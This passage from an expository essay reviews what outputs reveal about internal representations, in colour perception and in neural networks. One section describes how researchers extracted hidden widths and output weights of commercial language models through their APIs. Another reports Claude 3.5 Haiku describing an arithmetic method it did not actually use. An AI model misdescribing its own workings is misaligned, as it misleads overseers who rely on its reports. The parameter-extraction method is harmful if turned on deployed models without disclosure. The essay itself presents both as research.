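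Block also describes an adult who seems to have colour categories without being able to apply colour concepts to what he sees. He had been an insurance company's expert on car paint before a stroke damaged the left side of his brain. He could still state the usual colours of most familiar things, but he had great difficulty naming colours he saw. Sometimes he reasoned his way to the answer, for example that a sample was the colour of blood and so must be red. Yet he scored at the low end of the normal range when he had to choose the disc whose two halves belonged to the same colour category. Whether he could name a colour correctly didn't predict whether he could categorise it correctly.

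The case is good evidence that sorting colours and naming them depend on partly separate processes in the brain. It is less clear that the sorting used labels. If he saw colours as closer to typical shades than they were, two halves from the same category would tend to look more alike to him, and he could have chosen the right disc by appearance.

### Monkeys that match colours

If infants' colour categories come from inborn features of the visual system, other primates with similar vision might have them too. One earlier study found human-like categories in macaques, but its comparisons between categories were accidentally easier than those within a category. Another found a boundary between blue and green in humans but not in baboons.

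Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *The origin of color categories*, trained four macaques to match colours and recorded 209,456 trials. A monkey saw a disc in one of 64 hues, waited for less than a second after it disappeared, and then chose one of four discs by looking at it. Only the disc that matched exactly earned a reward. If a monkey has a colour category, its errors should be biased towards the category's centre for hues on either side of it.

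A standard analysis seemed to show that the monkeys shared two categories, centred on peach and teal. But errors can also lean towards part of the colour circle because the hues there look closer together than the colour space implies. Garside and colleagues separated the two explanations by comparing mistakes between neighbouring hues. If a category is centred on hue 10, a monkey should mistake hue 12 for hue 11 more often than 11 for 12. If the hues merely look closer together than the colour space implies, the two mistakes should be equally common.

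The monkeys' combined errors fitted the uneven colour space better, so Garside and colleagues concluded that the animals shared no colour categories. One monkey, however, had lopsided errors around a pea green. The method can therefore detect a category, and a monkey can form one without language. The researchers also reanalysed human results, including those of Bae and colleagues, and found signs of both an uneven colour space and shared categories.

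This counts against the idea that the visual system humans share with macaques is enough to produce colour categories, but it doesn't rule out an inborn tendency that only humans have. Garside and colleagues suggest that language may explain why people agree on colour categories. They point out that the infants in previous studies were at least several months old and had already been exposed to a lot of their culture. But 4-month-olds don't know any colour words, so language could have affected them only indirectly.

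An uneven colour space might also explain part of the infants' results. Franklin's group and Kuriki and colleagues both relied on standard colour spaces to make the differences within and between categories equal. If those spaces understate the difference between the studies' blues and greens, infants may have reacted more strongly to a change between blue and green simply because the colours differed more, without any label or pull towards typical shades.

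However, the test with neighbouring hues can't distinguish a representation of the category from a bias in memory. If a monkey remembers every hue as slightly closer to a typical green than it was, its errors will be skewed towards that green whether or not it has a representation that means just "green".

### Testing infants for a label

The Dissimilarity Test could distinguish a category label from a pull towards category centres, but Westfall and Green know of no persuasive evidence that colour perception passes it. Under the two-peaked prior, two greens can look less alike than a green and a blue, as the test requires. A yellowish green measured at −3 is perceived at −1.5, a bluish green at 4 is perceived at 3.1, and a greenish blue at 6 is perceived at 6.9. The perceived distance from the bluish green is therefore 4.6 to the yellowish green but only 3.8 to the greenish blue.

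Suppose that infants see the bluish green until they lose interest, and then see the yellowish green and the blue side by side. If they respond only to how different the colours look, they should prefer the yellowish green. If they respond mainly to a category label, they should prefer the blue. The experimenter would first have to check that the bluish green looks more like the blue to infants, for example by measuring how quickly they look at a bluish-green patch on each of the other colours.

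Infants do seem to pass a similar test with shapes. Westfall and Green cite a 2012 study in which infants aged 1.5 to 6 months, once used to a solid disc, showed more renewed interest in a ring than in a solid triangle, although the ring looks more like the disc. A 2016 study extended the finding to infants no more than four days old. In another 2016 experiment, 6-month-olds looked longer when a disc went behind a screen and a ring appeared about two seconds later, or the reverse. Westfall and Green take this as a sign that infants can use the category to form expectations, which Block says they don't normally do with colour. But remembering the exact shape would be enough to produce the result of the screen experiment.

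Even if infants preferred the blue in the colour experiment, the label might be in memory rather than in perception. A version based on apparent motion, like Chen's experiment with discs and rings, would depend less on memory. The bluish green would appear first, followed by the yellowish green on one side and the blue on the other. If infants' eyes consistently followed the movement towards the yellowish green, a pull towards typical shades could not explain it, and a label in perception would be more likely.

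## How much of a neural network's internal code do its outputs determine?

A language model gives researchers far more data than an infant in a looking experiment, who provides one number per trial, the time spent looking. The model produces a probability for each of tens of thousands of possible next pieces of text, and researchers can test it on as many inputs as they like. The exact probabilities, combined with knowledge of the network's general form, determine the activations in its final layer up to a simple kind of change. Approximate probabilities can leave even that layer largely undetermined, and outputs constrain earlier layers even less.

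### Networks with identical outputs

Many image classifiers and language models produce their probabilities in the same way. The network turns an input x into a list of numbers, f(x), which is its final activation. It also has a list of the same length, g(y), for each possible output y. To score an output, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, which gives f(x)·g(y). The probability is proportional to the exponential of the score:

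p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x)·g(y))

For example, suppose that a photograph of a beagle has the final activation (2, 1) and that the network has three labels.

| Label | g(y) | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0) | 2 | 72.7% |
| Wolf | (0, 1) | 1 | 26.8% |
| Car | (−1, −1) | −3 | 0.5% |

If we double every number in the activations and halve every number in the label lists, the beagle's activation becomes (4, 2) and the list for "dog" becomes (0.5, 0), but the score is still 2. The other scores stay the same too. The outputs also stay the same if we double only the first number in each activation and halve only the first number in each label's list. In general, any reversible linear change to the activations leaves the outputs unchanged if the label lists change to compensate.

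Roeder and colleagues showed in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) that identical outputs allow only these differences. If two networks of this form give the same probabilities for every input and output, and a condition called diversity holds, then a reversible linear change turns one network's final activations into the other's.

The proof is short. The logarithm of the ratio between two labels' probabilities equals the difference between their scores. For the beagle, the difference is 5 between "dog" and "car" and 4 between "wolf" and "car". If the activation is (a, b), the label lists in the table give two equations:

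2a + b = 5
a + 2b = 4

The only solution is a = 2 and b = 1. An outsider can't solve the equations because they don't have the label lists. But in both networks the same log-ratios are a reversible linear function of the activation, so each network's activations must be a linear function of the other's.

The diversity condition ensures that there are enough equations. With only the labels "dog" and "wolf", the beagle would give one equation, a − b = 1, which (2, 1) and (100, 99) both satisfy. The labels must therefore outnumber the entries in the activation, and both labels and activations must vary in every direction. Language models easily have enough outputs, as Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues note in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025). GPT-2, an early language model, has about 50,000 possible outputs, each a piece of text, and its activations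 have far fewer entries.

A neural network's outputs determine its final layer only up to an invertible linear change, the same ambiguity that colour matching leaves about the eye's receptors. That still rules out many arrangements. Such a change can turn a circle into an oval but not into a straight line, so if one network's final layer arranged the days of the week in a loop, every network with the same outputs would too. Likewise, if a flat boundary separates dogs from other animals in one network's final layer, a flat boundary separates them in the others'.

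But reversible linear changes generally preserve neither distances nor angles, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. Suppose a husky is at (3.5, 1) and a wolf at (2, 3). The beagle at (2, 1) is 1.5 from the husky and 2 from the wolf. Doubling every animal's first number puts the beagle 3 from the husky and still 2 from the wolf, so the beagle's nearest neighbour changes. The outputs therefore can't show whether distances in the final layer correspond to how similar the animals are, the kind of correspondence Kosslyn required of a depictive format.

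Researchers disagree about whether such a change matters. According to Klabunde and colleagues, one group treats activations that differ in this way as equivalent, because the next layer could reverse the change. Another group objects that training can go differently after such a change, even though the outputs start out the same.

The theorem is consistent with Anderson's proof that systems with different formats can behave identically, because it applies only to networks that store a list of numbers and read it out by multiplying and adding. A giant lookup table could give the same probabilities without any such list. So the theorem assumes the general type of code and shows that the outputs determine most of the remaining details.

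### Networks with nearly identical outputs

Two separately trained networks almost never give exactly the same probabilities. Researchers often measure the difference with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. This is the average, weighted by the first network's probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of the first network's probability for each output to the second's. It is zero when the networks agree exactly, and disagreements about outputs that are very unlikely under the first network hardly affect it.

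Nielsen and colleagues proved that the KL divergence can be arbitrarily small while the final activations are far from linearly related. For example, in a small case with four labels, each label's list is an arrow on a compass, and each photograph's activation is an arrow of length 1 pointing the same way as its label.

| Direction | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| East | dog | dog |
| North | cat | truck |
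| West | truck | cat |
| South | ship | ship |

Suppose the label arrows have length 3. Given a photograph of a dog, both networks assign "dog" a probability of 90.7 per cent. Network 1 gives "cat" 4.5 per cent and "truck" 0.2 per cent, and Network 2 swaps those two figures. The KL divergence between their outputs is about 0.13. If the label arrows grow to length 10 while the activations stay the same, both networks give "dog" 99.99 per cent, and the divergence falls to about 0.0005.

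The arrows for "dog" and "truck" point in opposite directions in Network 1 but are at right angles in Network 2. A linear change always sends opposite arrows to opposite arrows, so no linear change can turn one arrangement into the other. The networks still give different ratios between the probabilities of "cat" and "truck", and the equations for recovering an activation depend on such ratios. But both probabilities have become so small that the KL divergence is hardly affected by the difference.

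Nielsen and colleagues simulated a pair of networks built on the same principle. When they lengthened the label arrows from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. They also scored how well a linear map could relate the two networks' activations, where 1 is a perfect match, and the score never rose above 0.001. The result also applies to training, because a network that gives every training example's correct label a probability close to 1 has almost no error left to reduce, and two such networks can arrange their activations in completely different ways.

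To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They limited the final activation to two numbers so that they could plot it. Photographs of each class formed a cluster. Trucks were always next to cars, but their other neighbor was ships in one network and horses in another. These two networks had almost the same error on new photographs (1.19 and 1.18), but their score for linear relatedness was only 0.55.

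This experiment is weaker than the theorem. The two networks performed equally well, but their output probabilities differed substantially, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. The two-dimensional layer also forced ten classes close together, which gives clusters many more ways to swap places than a layer with thousands of dimensions might.

Networks whose outputs are close enough under a stricter measure must have activations that are close to linearly related. Nielsen and colleagues defined a distance that compares the logarithms of the probabilities for nearly all labels, however unlikely, so a fall from one in a thousand to one in a million counts as a big change. They proved that if the distance is at most ε and the final activation has M numbers, a measure of how far the activations are from being linearly related is at most 2Mε. That measure can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative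 only when ε is less than 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two numbers but about 0.0001 for 4,096. The CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for the bound to apply. In simpler simulations, wider networks tended to be closer by this distance and to have more similar activations.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, gave a similar guarantee for a simpler measure, the typical difference between the two networks' scores. They also found that the KL divergence limits this difference if no probability falls below some minimum, but the limit is too loose to be useful. If the minimum is one in a million, a KL divergence of one millionth guarantees only that the squared difference is below about 760.

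They then tested *distillation*, in which a "student" network learns to copy a "teacher" network's outputs. On synthetic images of birds, students that minimised the KL divergence matched or beat the teacher at naming the species. But a linear readout of their activations could hardly identify features such as the colour of a bird's crest, even though the same kind of readout worked well on the teacher. Students that copied the teacher's scores kept much more of this information in a linearly readable form. These students also ended up with a lower KL divergence, so the comparison isn't a clean test of the theorem. It does show that a student can match a teacher's labels without arranging its activations in the same way.

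### What can vary in earlier layers

All these results concern the final layer, and Nielsen and colleagues call the extension to earlier layers an open problem. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) completely solves a simpler case, networks with two layers of weights and no non-linear function between them. The first set of weights, W₁, turns the input into a hidden activation, and the second, W₂, turns that activation into the output. The output depends only on the product W₂W₁, so a change in one set of weights can make up for a change in the other.

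Imagine a network that receives the weight and colour of a ball, each as a number, and must report only the weight. Here are three ways to do it with two hidden units.

| Network | Hidden activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | (weight, 0) | first unit |
| Colourful | (weight, 5 × colour) | first unit |
| Mixed | (weight + colour, colour) | first unit minus second unit |

Suppose a heavy grey ball has the input (1, 0), a heavy red ball (1, 1) and a light grey ball (0, 0). In the lean network, the two heavy balls have the same hidden activation. In the colourful network, the heavy grey ball's activation is five times as far from the heavy red ball's as from the light grey ball's. All three networks give the same output for each ball.

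These hidden layers differ by more than a reversible linear change, because the lean network has lost the colour and no calculation could restore it. The theorem about final layers doesn't apply because the diversity condition fails. The output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer, so the rest can carry anything that the readout ignores or cancels out.

Braun and colleagues showed how much freedom this leaves. They took a network that had learned where various items belong in a hierarchy and found other weights that gave the same outputs but arranged the items' hidden activations in the shape of an elephant.

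Having to cope with new data or noise does not always force a network into a more sensible hidden arrangement. Braun and colleagues proved that the lowest possible error on a second set of data is compatible with almost any hidden arrangement. Noise in the input doesn't restrict the arrangement either, because it passes through both sets of weights and its effect depends only on their product. If the colour reading of a ball is slightly wrong, all three networks still report the correct weight.

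Noise in the weights themselves affects the two networks differently. Suppose the output weight from the second unit is off by 0.01. In the lean network, the second unit is always 0, so the output doesn't change. In the colourful network, the same error adds 0.05 to the output for a red ball. To resist such noise as well as possible, a network has to keep both its hidden activations and its output weights small, which rules out unnecessary activity. Braun and colleagues proved that all the most resistant networks for a given task have the same hidden activations except for rotations and reflections. These preserve distances, so the same inputs are represented as most alike in all of these networks. Minimising the sum of the squared weights has a similar effect, though it generally leads to a different arrangement of the activations.

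Someone who sees only the outputs can't tell whether a network meets these extra conditions. They would need to know how it was trained, or to disturb its weights and measure what happens. Training often does favour small weights, so elephants are unlikely to appear by accident. (Trained networks can still solve the same task in different ways.)

A non-linear network's hidden activations can also change without changing its outputs. Braun and colleagues trained such a network to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted it until the hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. Its answers for the training images stayed the same, although its probabilities may have changed. In another test, they used only changes that preserve the outputs exactly, such as adding hidden units whose output weights are zero. These changes alone altered which images had similar hidden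 activations.

A more detailed task narrows the possibilities in another way. If the network also had to report the colour of the ball, it could no longer discard the colour. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves a general version of this. If two representations contain the same information about a detailed task, such as naming the exact hue, they also contain the same information about any coarser one, such as saying whether the hue is red, but the reverse doesn't hold. The most demanding task is to reproduce the entire input. Two representations that contain the same information about that task must contain the same information about everything in the input, though the result doesn't show that they encode it in the same format.

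### Counting the numbers in the final layer

Researchers have used outputs to measure the size of the final activation in commercial language models, which the makers had kept secret. In the beagle example, the score for "car" is minus the sum of the other two scores for every photograph. An outsider who saw the three scores for many photographs could work out that only two of them vary freely, and that the final activation therefore has at least two entries.

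A language model may produce 100,000 scores for each input from a final activation of only a few thousand numbers, so every list of scores is a weighted sum of a few thousand basic lists. An observer can count the basic lists by collecting the scores for many inputs and checking whether each new list is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The number of lists that are not, called the *rank* of the scores, stops rising when it reaches the number of dimensions the final layer uses.

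Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tested the method on six open models whose width they could check. For five of them, the result was within about one of the true width. For GPT-2 Small, whose final activation has 768 numbers, the method gave 757, and the researchers found that the activations occupy only 757 dimensions. As with colour matching, the method gives the number of independent signals that reach the output, which may be smaller than the number of units.

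Carlini and colleagues then applied their method to two of OpenAI's models, ada and babbage, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. For less than $20, they also recovered the whole table of weights between the final activation and the scores, but only up to a linear transformation, and they proved that an outsider can't recover the weights exactly. After they reported the weakness, OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) used a similar method to estimate that OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo had a width of about 4,096.

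The method needs the scores or probabilities, not just the words a model prints. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) explains that a narrow final layer limits which combinations of probabilities a model can produce, but does not necessarily limit which word is most probable. A user who sees only the most probable word may therefore be unable to infer the layer's width.

Knowing more about a model's design can reduce the remaining ambiguity. Many language models have a step that gives every final activation the same length, so they all lie on a sphere. A linear change can stretch the sphere into an oval, but an observer who knows that it should be a sphere can undo the stretching. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains that this leaves only rotations and reflections, so the distances between activations are determined. The paper also warns that the rank can overstate how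 many quantities vary independently. For example, points on a circle span two dimensions, although one number is enough to locate each point.

### Reconstructing similarities from word choices

People usually see only a language model's words, not its scores. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) asked how much words alone reveal about a model's hidden activations. They gave eight open language models two tasks that psychologists use to study how people organise the meanings of words. In the forced-choice task, a model saw a noun and 16 other words and chose the two most closely related to the noun. In free association, it saw a noun and produced five words of its own. The study covered 5,000 common English nouns and more than 17.5 million trials.

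Researchers studied eight language models. For each model, they treated two nouns as similar if the nouns led it to choose or produce similar words. They then compared these similarities with the similarities between the model's hidden activations for the same nouns. For comparison, they also tried to predict the activation similarities from two older models, FastText and BERT, and from the hidden activations of the other seven models.

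| Source of the predicted similarities | Average correlation with hidden similarities |
|---|---|
| Hidden activations of the other models | 0.74 |
| The model's own forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

The forced choices did better than free association because every noun appeared with the same set of possible answers across the experiment. In free association, two related nouns might lead to lists with no words in common, which makes their similarity harder to measure.

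A correlation of 0.43 means that the choices account for only about 18 per cent of the variation in hidden similarity. The other models' activations predicted hidden similarity much better, even though they contain nothing about the particular model's behaviour. When Schiekiera and colleagues added the forced choices to a prediction based on FastText, BERT and the other models' activations, the share of variation explained rose by only about two percentage points. Most of what they could predict about a model's hidden similarities was therefore common to language models in general.

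The method depends on regularities in how trained models work. Braun and colleagues' networks show that similarities between hidden activations can change while the outputs stay the same, so word choices need not reflect those similarities. Even a perfect correlation would show only which nouns have similar activations, not what any part of an activation stands for or whether the parts combine like words in a sentence.

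### Extracting a model of the world from an agent's choices

The actions of an AI agent that pursues goals can reveal what information it has about its surroundings. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that anyone who can give a sufficiently capable agent goals and observe its choices can work out how its environment behaves. A *world model* here is the set of probabilities for what will happen next after each action in each situation.

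Suppose a door opens 70 per cent of the time when a robot pushes it. An observer gives the robot a goal that requires it to press either a red or a blue button and then push the door 50 times. If it presses red, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it presses blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. The button it presses shows which outcome it is aiming for.

If k is 10, a capable robot will press the blue button, because the door will almost certainly open more than 10 times. If k is 45, it will press the red one. The observer varies k to find where the robot switches buttons. An ideal robot switches when k reaches 35, which is 70 per cent of 50, so the observer learns how often the door opens without touching it or looking inside the robot.

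Real agents make mistakes, and the theorem allows for them. Let P be the true probability of an outcome and n the greatest number of steps in the goals that the agent can handle. Let δ be the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. The error in the observer's estimate is then at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Each push counts as two steps, one for reaching and pushing the door and one for the result. Fifty pushes and the button press make 101 steps. If the robot falls short by up to 10 per cent, the estimate of 0.7 can be off by at most about 0.07. The error shrinks as the robot handles longer goals or makes fewer mistakes.

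The argument needs goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be perfect at goals about only the next moment without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. If the robot is told to open the door now, for example, pushing is the best choice whether it works 10 per cent or 90 per cent of the time.

The theorem also assumes that the environment is unchanging, has a finite number of states and can be fully observed by the agent, and that the agent never chooses at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended it to agents that choose at random and to environments that they can't fully observe. Another problem is that no realistic agent is good at everything. Richens and colleagues tested agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and found that the agents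 failed completely at some goals. The extracted models were still fairly accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that agents with the required competence at every goal are generally impossible. An agent that is good at some goals must have accurate information only about the parts of the environment that matter for those goals.

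The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain enough information for an observer to calculate that the door opens 70 per cent of the time, but it doesn't show the format in which the agent stores that information. One robot could store the number 0.7 and use it to work out the odds, while another could store a long list of goals with the best first action for each. The two robots would make the same choices, so the observer would extract the same model from both. In the second robot, the list as a whole carries the information about the door, but no part of it stands for 0.7, which first appears in the observer's calculation. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved only that the agent's choices encode a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Even if the agent does store the number, its choices don't show whether it does so as a string of digits or as a voltage.

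## Do networks with similar outputs work in similar ways?

Theorems show how differently two networks could work while giving the same answers. Researchers can test how much trained networks actually differ internally, because anyone with a copy of a network can read all its weights and activations. In several well-known cases, a network's internal workings turned out to be unlike what its outputs suggested.

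### Recognising a bicycle without its shape

An image classifier can label a photograph "bicycle" without representing the bicycle's overall shape, with a frame joining two wheels. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) describes classifiers of this kind, called BagNets. A BagNet divides a photograph 224 pixels square into overlapping patches, which are 33 pixels square in the most accurate version. It gives each patch a score for every label, using only what is in that patch. It then averages each label's scores across the patches and picks the label with the highest average.

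Suppose a photograph of a bicycle has four patches. Two show wheels and score 6 each for "bicycle", one shows part of the frame and scores 4, and one shows sky and scores 0. The average is 4, and shuffling the patches doesn't change it. A picture of four loose wheels would average 6, which is higher than the score for the photograph of the bicycle.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the correct label was among the BagNet's five best guesses 87.6 per cent of the time. With patches only 17 pixels square, the figure was 80.5 per cent, about the same as for AlexNet, an early classifier which wasn't restricted to small patches. Some of the highest-scoring patches for the tench, a large fish, showed human fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up for the camera. The final score for "tench" is abstract in that many different photographs raise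 it, but it depends partly on things other than the fish.

BagNets were designed to be unable to use the arrangement of parts, so they show only that a classifier can work without it. Brendel and Bethge also looked for signs of the same strategy in ordinary classifiers. They scrambled photographs to keep the local textures but destroy the overall shapes. People found the scrambled photographs hard to recognise, but the accuracy of VGG-16, a popular network at the time, fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent.

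In another test, they covered several parts of a photograph, first one at a time and then all together. If a network adds up evidence from separate patches, the effect of covering all the parts should equal the sum of the effects of covering each one. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for parts more than 30 pixels apart, but less true of deeper and more accurate networks. It is therefore risky to assume that today's classifiers work like BagNets, even when they give the same labels.

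### Depth inside a generator of flat pictures

An image generator's output specifies an exact colour for every pixel, but not depth, or how far away things are. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) asked whether a generator's internal states also represent depth. They studied an early version of Stable Diffusion, which produces a picture that fits a written description by starting with random noise and removing some of it at each step. Its training included no information about depth.

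Chen and colleagues trained probes, which are simple programs that read a property from a network's activations. One kind estimated the depth at each place in the picture, and another marked each place as part of the main object or the background. The scenes had never existed, so they had no true depths to measure. The researchers instead used other programs' estimates from the finished pictures as the correct answers.

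The second kind of probe outlined the main object, and its score measured how well that outline overlapped with the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match. By the last of the 15 steps, the average score was 0.85. Probes trained on a copy of the network with random weights scored 0.30 at best. For depth, the typical error was 0.47 with the trained network and at least 0.95 with the random one.

Much of this information was present early. A probe could outline the main object at the second step, when the picture still looked like noise to a person. In one example, a probe could recover the layout of a hotel room at step 5, while a program that estimates depth from pictures failed on the same room until step 11.

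Chen and colleagues tested whether the generator used this information by changing it. They moved the outline of an object by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically, then adjusted the activations in the first five steps until the probe's output matched the new outline. When the generator finished the picture, the object had usually moved too. The typical overlap between the new outline and the object was 0.69, compared with a baseline of 0.46.

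This is good evidence that the generator represents depth and position before it determines the details of a picture. Depth is more abstract than colour in one respect, because a red car and a blue car can be equally far away. But the finding concerns the content of the representation more than its format. The network's designers arranged the activations that the probes read in a grid that matches the layout of the picture, and a grid of depths is still picture-like.

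### Adding on a clock and adding by the slice

The clearest case of two methods for one task comes from very small networks that learned *modular addition*, in which numbers start again from 0 at some limit, as hours do. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a network could learn modular addition by a method that resembles turning the hands of a clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) then described a second method in similar networks. Those networks added numbers from 0 to 58, but a 12-hour clock is enough to show how both methods work.

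In the *clock* method, each number is a point on a circle. Each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The network stores each point as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle, which are (0.50, −0.87) for 10 and (0, 1) for 3. Standard formulas from trigonometry then give the coordinates of the sum of the two angles:

first coordinate: 0.50 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87
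second coordinate: 0.50 × 1 + (−0.87) × 0 = 0.50

The point (0.87, 0.50) is at 30 degrees, which is the position of 1. The network scores each possible answer by how close its position is to this point, so 1 gets the highest score.

The *pizza* method starts with the same circle but takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, this is (0.25, 0.07), which lies on a line through the centre of the circle at 15 degrees. The halfway points for 0 and 1, for 6 and 7, and for every other pair that adds up to 1 lie on the same line. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the nearest line. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

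This method works poorly when two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, because their halfway point is at the centre, where all the lines meet. In general, the closer the halfway point is to the centre, the lower the score for the correct answer.

| Sum | Score for the correct answer, clock | Score for the correct answer, pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 3 + 9 | 1 | 0 |

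Networks compensate for this by using several circles that order the numbers differently, so two numbers on opposite sides of one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from a pizza network, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4 per cent right.

Someone who saw only the answers couldn't tell the two methods apart, but the scores differ in the way the table shows. In one network, with a single circle left in place, the pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for about 75 per cent. In another test, which required access to the network's internals, the researchers calculated how the scores would respond to small changes in the stored coordinates of each number. A pizza network takes a halfway point, which treats both numbers alike, so the two responses should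 match. In a clock network they generally shouldn't. One network scored 99 per cent and another 33 per cent, where 100 per cent means identical responses.

The networks differed in design. The clock method must multiply one input by another. A transformer can do this with its *attention* mechanism, which lets one input control how much another counts. Zhong and colleagues had held attention constant in the network that learned the pizza method. Other networks ran several imperfect copies of the pizza method at once, and some used no circles.

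Later work questioned how different the two methods are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the *Chinese remainder theorem*, which identifies a number by its remainders. For example, 7 is the only hour from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. In the networks, each group of neurons responds to numbers at roughly regular intervals, such as every fourth number, and the groups together identify the answer. The clock and pizza networks work in the same way at this level of description, but not at the more detailed one. So researchers who can see everything inside two systems still face Pylyshyn's question about the level of detail at which the systems count as equivalent.

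### Two networks that draw the same skull

The clock and pizza networks give different scores, but two networks can also give the same output for every possible input and still differ inside. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared small networks that take a pixel's position and return its colour. Running such a network on every pixel produces a picture that shows the network's output for every input.

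One of these networks draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors looked at 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked as parents for the next set. The website made small random changes to the parents' networks and had no target picture. Kumar and colleagues trained a network with the same layers and connections, starting from random weights. They trained it conventionally, by adjusting the weights to reduce its errors, until it drew an effectively identical skull.

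Since every neuron also has a value for each pixel, the researchers could draw a picture for each neuron. In the Picbreeder network, the left and right sides of these pictures matched from the early layers on, and separate neurons corresponded to the outline of the skull and to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's pictures showed a patchwork of irregular patterns, and their two sides didn't match until the final layer.

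The networks also differed when the researchers changed one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, changing one weight made the mouth taller or shorter, and changing another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture without any recognisable pattern.

Two networks can draw identical pictures in different ways. Suppose each draws a pair of round eyes with a radius of 5 pixels. The first network calculates how far each pixel is from the centre line, ignoring which side it is on, and uses one weight to set the size of both eyes. The second has a separate weight for each eye, and both happen to be 5. Changing one weight to 6 makes both eyes grow in the first network but only one in the second.

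The trained network might represent the symmetry in combinations of neurons, as Smolensky's network represents John without a unit for John. To check for this, Kumar and colleagues looked at combinations that captured most of the variation in the neurons' values, and also changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, and the Picbreeder one still produced sensible variations. The trained network therefore probably doesn't represent the symmetry in simple combinations of neurons, though both checks could have missed a more complicated code.

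*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) concludes more generally that two representations can be equivalent under observation but differ under intervention. It is much less certain how far the skull result applies to large models. Picbreeder's visitors chose pictures over many generations, which may have favoured networks in which small changes had pleasing effects, and most training doesn't select for this. For language models, Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. Six attempts with a model from 2020 are weak evidence about current ones. They also show a difference in outputs, whereas the skull matters because its outputs didn't reveal how the network worked internally.

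### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A language model's description of its own method may not match what happens inside it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, correctly answered 95 when asked to add 36 and 59. When researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school. But when they traced which internal features had contributed to the answer, they found two paths working in parallel.

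| What the model described | What the researchers traced |
|---|---|
| Add the ones: 6 + 9 = 15 | One path estimates that the sum is near 92 |
| Write 5 and carry 1 | Another path recalls that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5 |
| Add the tens: 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | Together they give 95, which is near 92 and ends in 5 |

The model's description is partly right, since both methods rely on a memorised fact about 6 and 9. But the model described carrying a 1, and the researchers found that it made a rough estimate instead.

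They also tested the path for the last digit with an intervention. The same feature for 6 and 9 was active when the model predicted the year of an academic article from the journal's volume number, 36, and the year before the journal's first volume, 1959. When they replaced this feature with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit.

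Anthropic suggests the mismatch comes from training. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but it had to find its own way of calculating the sums. If so, its explanation is better evidence of how people write about arithmetic than of how the model does it.

Descriptions can also be accurate. When the model wrote out its working for a problem involving the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the intermediate step of taking the square root of 64. When it wrote that it had calculated the cosine of a large number, they found no sign of a calculation. This is weaker evidence than a positive finding, because their method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even for short prompts. Someone reading only the model's answers could not have told the two cases apart.

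### Can a model report what is in its activations?

To check a report about an internal state, an experimenter has to know what the state is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, solved this by adding a known state to a model. He recorded the model's activations when it had to talk about a word such as "bread", then subtracted the average activations for other words. He used the difference as a pattern for bread. He told the model that he might inject a thought into its network, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed a thought and what the thought was about.

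The model succeeded only if it answered coherently, named the right concept, and claimed to notice something before mentioning that concept. The order matters because a model that has already written "bread" could work out from its own words that something was pushing it towards bread.
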